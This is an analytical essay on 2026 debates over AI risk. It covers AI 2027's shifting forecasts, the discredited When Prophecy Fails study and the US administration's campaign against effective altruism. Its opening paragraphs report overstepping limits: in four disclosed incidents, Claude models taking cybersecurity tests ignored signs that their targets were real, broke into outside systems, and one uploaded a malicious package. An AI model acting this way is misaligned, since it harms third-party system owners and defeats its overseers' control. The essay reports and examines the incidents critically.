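The most important evidence so far comes from accidents. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

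People asked Anthropic's models to break into systems, told them it was safe and connected them to the internet by mistake. The models had reasons to suspect that the systems belonged to somebody, but they carried on. Nobody at Anthropic wanted that, as the first two predictions of the pessimistic theory would suggest. A pessimist will say that a trustworthy model would have stopped. A sceptic will blame the people who set the task, since the models hid nothing and were pursuing a goal they had been given.

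The incidents support some steps of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument better than others. They show that training does not reliably produce restraint, even at a company that puts great effort into it, but not that a model had a secret aim or would kill anyone. The lack of concealment is only modest evidence against the more alarming account, because a model that thinks it is taking an authorised test has little to conceal.

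The four incidents bear most directly on the fifth step. Barnett and colleagues deny that a sharp line separates AIs that people can correct from AIs that they cannot. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but could not conquer the world, and argue that AIs will pass through a similar middle stage in which people can see problems and fix them. Anthropic found and published the four incidents, so correction is possible at this stage. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if you try to enslave dragons, it matters little how slowly they grow up, because they will roast you once they are mature. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody has any data on dragons. Later models will provide data on AI. If developers correct this recklessness and it does not return in situations they never trained for, the sceptics will have good evidence for gradual improvement. If later models do the same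 things and also start to hide them, the dragon analogy will look more relevant.

### *When Prophecy Fails*

People who compare AI forecasts with prophecy usually have in mind the story of Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago. In 1954 she announced that beings from outer space had warned her of a flood on 21 December, and that a flying saucer would rescue her followers. The psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter sent observers to join the group and pretend to believe. No saucer came, and before dawn Martin received a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light.

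*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that the believers, who had avoided publicity, began to seek converts after the prediction failed. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with what they have done. Someone who has given up a job to await a saucer cannot easily admit the mistake. Persuading others makes the belief feel more plausible and eases the discomfort. Festinger and his colleagues expected this only with five conditions in place: deep conviction, a sacrifice that is hard to undo, a prediction definite enough for events to refute it, a clear refutation, and the support of fellow believers.

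Later evidence has cast doubt on the story. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly used newly unsealed papers from the study and found that members had tried to win converts before the date, and that the group soon broke up and stopped recruiting afterward. The researchers had also influenced the events they were supposed to observe. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had brought about the story's climax. Kelly concludes that the book's central claims are false and that the researchers knew it.

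Critics of AI forecasters can no longer cite Festinger as proof that a missed date makes believers more fervent, because his case has been discredited. Some believers do persist after a prophecy fails, as William Miller did when he recalculated his date in 1844. But critics need to look at what the AI forecasters themselves did. Two of Festinger's conditions are still useful for this. A forecast has to be definite enough to fail, and someone has to admit it when it does.

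### The changing dates of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, and his co-authors included Alexander and the forecaster Eli Lifland. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and in mid-2030 a superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes this ending at the start of a sceptical essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Writing on 23 November, he observed that 2027 was about six weeks away. He also reports, fairly, that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had called 2027 only the most likely single year and that their median forecasts were later.

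A forecaster's median is the date by which they think an event is 50% likely to have happened, and it can fall years after the most likely year. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, and 10% in each of the next two years. The most likely year is 2027, but the total is only 45% by the end of 2029, so the median falls in 2030. Lifland complains in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers exaggerated the delay by comparing the old most likely year with a new median.

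The authors were partly responsible for the confusion. Lifland said in an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the scenario roughly followed lead author Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication his median had moved to 2028, so the story's dates were already earlier than he expected. Lifland defends such detail by saying that vague stories are more likely to be true, but a specific one gives people something to examine.

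The table shows how the two men's medians changed. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Some of the early figures come from statements about slightly different events.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – | – |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 | Lifland had underestimated progress on two tests of AI |
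| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo accepted an argument that strong test results would leave gaps in real ability; Lifland's models gave earlier dates |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Progress slower than in the scenario; corrections to one model and results from a new one |
| April 2026 | About 18 months earlier | About 18 months earlier | AI was completing longer coding tasks sooner than they had expected |
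| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods based on programmers' speed and companies' revenue |

In the nine months after publication, Kokotajlo pushed his median back by about two and a half years. This is the part of the record that most resembles a prophet postponing the end. But the scenario's date hadn't passed, so a failed prediction hadn't forced the change, and within three months he had reversed much of it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

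The group also grades its own forecasts. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Another way of averaging the same results gave 75%, but they chose the lower figure because they thought it the better indicator. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70% to 90%. They also listed misses. China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario said it would, and the companies' security was worse than predicted. The biggest error concerned how much attention the public would pay to AI, although they questioned whether the survey they had picked was a good measure. Believers often explain away a miss like that, but the group published the miss along with its explanation, so readers can see both.

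The largest change of the year came after METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, reported on 5 November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it, would probably arrive in 2027 if companies didn't deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They now also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

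They relied on METR's report more than on any other evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. The part due to AI then brings the pace to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times normal,

which is five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues admit that even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance to such a speed by November, and they discuss why it was wrong. Their new forecast has weak points too. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times when it varied its assumptions. The same report says that the public version omits the evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. A forecast that moves this far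 because of one report about one company could easily move back.

Other people changed their minds at the same time. Mowshowitz (2026) collects their reactions, including those of many sceptics, in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. Forecasters who know one another and read the same report are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were.

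If a prophecy is constantly postponed, the time left until the predicted event doesn't shrink. Checking for this pattern helps to distinguish Kokotajlo's forecasts from such a prophecy. His median for AGI was 52 years off in 2018, about ten in late 2020, between four and five at the end of 2022, and two or three in early 2025. It rose to nearly five in January 2026 and then fell again. The interval has mostly shrunk, as it should if AGI is approaching, but this would also happen if he had simply become more excited. The check therefore shows that he hasn't constantly postponed the date, but it doesn't show that he is right.

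Two features of the group's forecasts make them harder to refute. The group has used several milestones, such as a superhuman coder, an automated coder and a superhuman researcher, and outsiders can easily lose track of which one a date refers to. Since August the forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so if governments or companies slow it down, a missed date will be little evidence against the forecast. The assumption is reasonable for people who are campaigning for a slowdown, but they should say in advance how much of a slowdown would excuse a missed date.

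Test scores may not resolve the dispute either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that two people can expect the same scores but disagree about how much they mean, and so about when AI will match human abilities, citing Lifland and Mechanize as an example. Even if a superhuman AI researcher arrived on schedule, that would confirm only that AI was advancing quickly. Barnett and colleagues could accept that and still expect developers to keep such a system under control.

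The 2027 forecast can nevertheless be tested. If the year ends without a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody has slowed the technology down, an event that all the authors called likely will not have happened. One miss would not refute a forecast of, say, 60%, but it should lower confidence in the methods behind it.

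## The US government's attack on effective altruism in 2026

In September 2026, people in Washington argued about why forecasters were making such claims about 2027, which anyone can check when the year is over. Senior officials traced the alarm about AI to effective altruism and urged Americans to reject it. Marc Andreessen had made most of their accusations three years earlier in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay on the website of his investment firm, a16z. The essay appeared on 6 June 2023 and ran to nearly 7,000 words, according to *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* (Guzman, 2023).

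### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen took his main distinction from economists' accounts of Prohibition. Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they thought it was wicked, and bootleggers profited from the ban by selling it illegally. In AI, as SiliconANGLE (2023) summarised the essay, the Baptists are the missionaries of a moral panic and the bootleggers take advantage of it. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the 2008 financial crisis, after which reformers wanted to break up the biggest banks and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, but the same banks are now much larger. He expects AI regulation to protect big AI companies in the same way. This worry is sensible, and he points out that it applies even when the Baptists are right.

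He then stretches the category by writing that anyone who receives a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. By that standard, a paid epidemiologist and an investor whose fortune depends on the public staying calm about AI are bootleggers too.

Andreessen explains sincere believers differently, saying that AI risk "has developed into a cult". He compares it to Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family, and calls it a case of millenarianism, the belief that a total transformation of society is coming. To prove this, he quotes a definition from Wikipedia and inserts AI into it in square brackets. The early parts fit fairly well, but the ending does not. He matches "a new, purified world" with "AI bans", which would leave people in roughly the world they already have. For the believers' reward, he suggests that others might at least admit they were right, which is much less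 than Moravec and Kurzweil offered.

Andreessen also argues in the essay that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. But a program can pursue a task recklessly without being alive, as the break-ins by Anthropic's models showed. He also accepts a principle that his successors mostly forgot, that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives."

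### From Coxon's resignation to the White House memo

White House criticism of effective altruism goes back at least to 2025, and two disputes in 2026 drew in other officials. The first, in February, was between the Defense Department and Anthropic over a contract worth roughly $200 million. Officials insisted on using Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Fortune (2026), while the company objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and accused it of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to force the military into submission. The dispute was about what the government could do with AI and had little to do with losing control of it.

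The second quarrel began on Tuesday 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. Coxon wrote that both companies were racing towards a superintelligence that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior figures sounded calmer in the press than they did in private. In his view, many people at OpenAI carried on because they had not taken in what was at stake. He said that people at Anthropic did understand the stakes, but thought nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to pace themselves, though he thought that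 preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Hubinger supported them by giving his estimate of the odds of extinction. Coxon's thread is mainly testimony about what insiders believe. It is useful evidence against the theory that the companies made up the danger for publicity, which he denied outright, but weaker evidence about the danger itself, because he doesn't set out the insiders' reasons. His warning has a date, as prophecies do, but it includes no paradise or chosen survivors, and he thinks people can still prevent the disaster.

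The heads of the AI companies also backed slower AI development on Saturday 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei published an essay calling for this at 10 a.m., and said that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet within as little as six months. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, agreed at 7 p.m. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued for slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing the risks could catch up.

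President Trump responded to the warnings on Monday 14 September, describing them as part of a "sick conspiracy". He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and grouped fear of AI with the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump then telephoned a technology conference in Los Angeles, where Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, was being interviewed on stage. Trump told the audience over the loudspeaker that "the robots will not be taking over".

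Other officials focused on the movement. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the department's negotiations with Anthropic, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, an investor and podcaster who had been Trump's White House AI adviser and still advised him from outside, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated". By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing a government campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

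A week later, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) revealed a memo circulating in the White House, written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", that Amodei helped build the movement's network, and that the movement puts "shrimp over families". The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism, rights for digital minds and Sam Bankman-Fried, without directly connecting any of them to Amodei. Even if Amodei held all of those views, they would not affect whether an AI might resist shutdown.

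### Religion, ideology or self-interest

The speakers made several different accusations, which the table separates.

| Speaker | Date | Words | Accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | June 2023 | "Cult"; "Bootleggers" | Religion and self-interest |
| Hegseth | February 2026 | "Sanctimonious rhetoric" | Insincerity |
| Trump | September 2026 | "Hoax"; "sick conspiracy" | Deception |
| Defense Department | September 2026 | "Americanism, not effective altruism" | A foreign or disloyal ideology |
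| Michael | September 2026 | "Deep-rooted ideology" | Ideology |
| Sacks | From 2025 | "Doomer Industrial Complex"; "regulatory capture"; "psyop" | Self-interest and manipulation |
| Trump's outside adviser | September 2026 | "AI-doom pipeline" | Alien values and a hidden network |

Hardly any of this is strictly a religion comparison. "Sanctimonious" has religious overtones, but the officials on the list did not call anyone a cult. Curi and Caputo write that the memo portrays effective altruism as "cultish", but that is their own description, not a quotation. The campaign used the dismissive claim without the descriptive and explanatory work that might have supported it.

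The accusations of hoax and ideology also conflict, because people who spread a hoax know that it is false, whereas people with a deep-rooted ideology believe what they say. Andreessen's scheme avoids the contradiction by applying the two explanations to different people. Under that scheme, however, nothing a person does could count in favour of the warning, since someone who gains by warning about AI is a bootlegger and someone who gives up a job over it is a Baptist.

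After the four executives spoke up on 12 September, Sacks proposed a test. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. The test is fairer than calling everyone a fraud, but its result would be hard to interpret. A company that honestly fears a race may still refuse to slow down alone because its rivals would carry on without it, which is the trap Coxon described. Even if a refusal did show that the two companies were insincere, it wouldn't show how large the danger is.

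### The officials' best arguments

The argument about China is the most serious, and it would be just as strong if the people proposing a slowdown were religious. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) explains that the administration treats American technological supremacy as a matter of national security, so it sees any delay as a strategic danger. Berkowitz saw no sign of similar second thoughts in China. Amodei himself accepts the constraint, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, and that if they slowed any further, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

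Suppose, with invented figures, that American companies are eight months ahead and agree to work at three-quarters of their present speed, while Chinese companies carry on as before. Each month of restraint uses up a quarter of a month of the lead, which therefore lasts

8 ÷ 0.25 = 32 months.

American developers could slow down modestly for a while without losing their lead, but they would lose it if they slowed down permanently. If Chinese developers partly depend on copying American models, they would slow down too and the lead would last longer. The argument also depends on the assumption that whoever finishes first will be able to control the result. Sacks and Amodei disagree about how safe that assumption is, and knowing who is ahead would not resolve their disagreement.

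The second argument concerns money. Sacks was already saying in 2025 that Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to effective altruism, had paid for a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. As evidence that "propaganda money" had changed American opinion, he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, according to Fortune (2025). The comparison proves very little, because the two countries differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, and a single poll cannot show what Americans thought before the grants.

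He has a better point about how many independent voices there are. Open Philanthropy funded researchers who study the danger, campaigners who publicise it, and the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate. Experts who share a donor can all be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they are not fully independent.

Officials also suspect that a small network is steering policy while using other people as a front. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) gave them something to cite in May. It discussed Humans First, a group that calls for careful regulation of AI and is led by Amy Kremer, a longtime supporter of Trump. The newspaper asked whether she might be the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement that effective altruists had launched, though asking this does not establish that she is. Still, if donors do work through groups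 that appear unconnected to them, legislators and the groups' own members ought to know. Distaste for the movement extends beyond Trump's allies. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous.

### The money and Anthropic's ties

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded AI safety for years. Scribner notes that it also reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. That grant, its best-known, fits Sacks's theory poorly because it helped build one of the companies he wants to protect from regulation. It fits Gebru and Torres's theory better, since they think the same movement drives both the fear of AI and the race to build it.

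Anthropic does have ties to effective altruism. Scribner cites a *Time* investigation that found deep connections to the movement among the company's early staff and funders. Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, is married to a former head of a philanthropy concerned with AI safety. Torres expects the movement to gain billions of dollars when Anthropic goes public.

Anthropic's leaders deny belonging to the effective altruism movement. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps write the principles that guide Claude, called effective altruism "not a theme of the organization", and Dario Amodei has said in interviews that he is not a member. The company still has financial and personal connections to the movement, but they don't show that the movement directs it. The memo's claim about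 Amodei's role in founding effective altruism is even weaker. Forlini traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities.

The test of self-interest and small networks applies to the accusers as well. Sacks co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast by technology investors. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that he is co-chairman of the president's science council, where another of the four hosts sits alongside Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg. In the spring, an Anthropic model called Mythos so alarmed the White House that officials considered reviewing the most advanced models for 90 days before release. Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was far too long. Sacks has also endorsed an operation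 with more than $100 million to spend on the midterm elections, partly to punish candidates who favoured stricter rules. A White House spokesman replied that Trump listens to many experts and that his openness to technology leaders has widened America's lead. That may be true, but the weakening of the 90-day review is a clearer example of a few well-placed people changing federal policy on AI than anything in the case against effective altruism.

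### Answers to the campaign

Forlini describes the attacks as an attempt to discredit a much wider anxiety about AI before it turns into law. But as Andreessen himself has said, impugning people's motives is not enough. A voter who learned that effective altruists had funded every safety researcher in the country would have reason to check whether anyone else was worried, and many people are. Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, asked governments that same week for "cast-iron guarantees" on the safety of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Members of Congress begged the Speaker of the House to keep them in session so they could act. And, as Politico's poll showed, worried Americans vastly outnumber effective altruists.

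The choice of Amodei as the face of "doomerism" is also odd because he had warned against doomerism himself eight months before the memo. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) used the word to mean both the belief that disaster is inevitable and the habit of thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices had used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and had demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought a backlash was bound to follow. This is a careful version of the comparison with religion, because it explains what is wrong with a particular way of talking and leaves the risk itself open to argument. Presenting himself as a moderate also serves Amodei's interests as the head of an AI company.

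### Critics who distrust everyone

Several writers on the left accepted neither the administration's account nor the companies'. The science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect on 7 October, that the AI industry had imposed the extinction story on the public. He thought it strange that a junior researcher's resignation should cause a political panic when Bostrom and others had been saying much the same for years. He was more dismayed that journalists hardly asked where the claims came from and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. He thought Silicon Valley had cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else could understand, and that claims of danger helped to advertise those inventions. He doubted that the industry's boosters and doomers differed much.

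Ball is right about expertise. Knowing how to train a language model doesn't qualify anyone to predict how governments and companies will behave around it, and "greater than 10%" is a judgement rather than a measurement. His claim that the industry invented the story fits the dates less well. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were making the argument before there was much of an industry to advertise, and Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely about the danger. The industry may well have exploited the story, but that doesn't show that it invented it. Like the officials, Ball explains why people repeat the warning but doesn't examine whether it is correct.

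The newsletter of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 took a similar position on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, under the motto "The enemy of my enemy is not my friend." It quoted Gebru's description of effective altruism as "a dangerous cult rooted in eugenics", so the bluntest religious language about the movement in 2026 came from opponents of the administration. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, applied such language to the people building AI, calling them "worshippers of machines". She argued that nobody has to wonder whether AI might one day destroy the world while its data centres are burning so much gas, and cited a 7.65-gigawatt plant planned for an Amazon site in Texas. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, mocked the administration's hostility to "both effectiveness and altruism", but thought that rich men in Silicon Valley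 had adopted the philosophy to justify their own wealth and power.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, drew the most practical conclusion, that the government should regulate AI companies without letting Amodei take charge. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Sacks also suspects that the companies want to write their own rules, but he concludes that the government should leave them alone. Because the same suspicion can support either policy, it can't settle which one is right.

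### Opinion and policy after September

Forlini observed that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began, and cited the Politico poll. But the pollsters interviewed people between 13 and 15 September, while Trump and the Defense Department were still posting their first attacks, so the poll is closer to a baseline than a measure of the campaign's effect. In the October Associated Press poll, most Americans wanted the government to keep AI under human control, which suggests that the campaign did not persuade most people that the subject was a hoax. To find out whether it persuaded some people or drove others the opposite way, pollsters would have needed to ask the same people the same question before and after the campaign.

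Basu reports that researchers inside the AI companies feared that worrying about catastrophe would gradually come to be seen as a sign of opposing Trump. Nobody has shown that the campaign caused or widened the gap in concern between liberals and conservatives.

The administration did not change its policy. Trump rejected an international slowdown and announced that he would appoint a new AI czar. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence in September. It had not become law by early December, when Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech that Newsweek reported. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily, which at least partly answers Sacks's dare. Amodei rejected the view of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed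 chance of disaster, and argued that the risk depends on what companies and governments choose to do.
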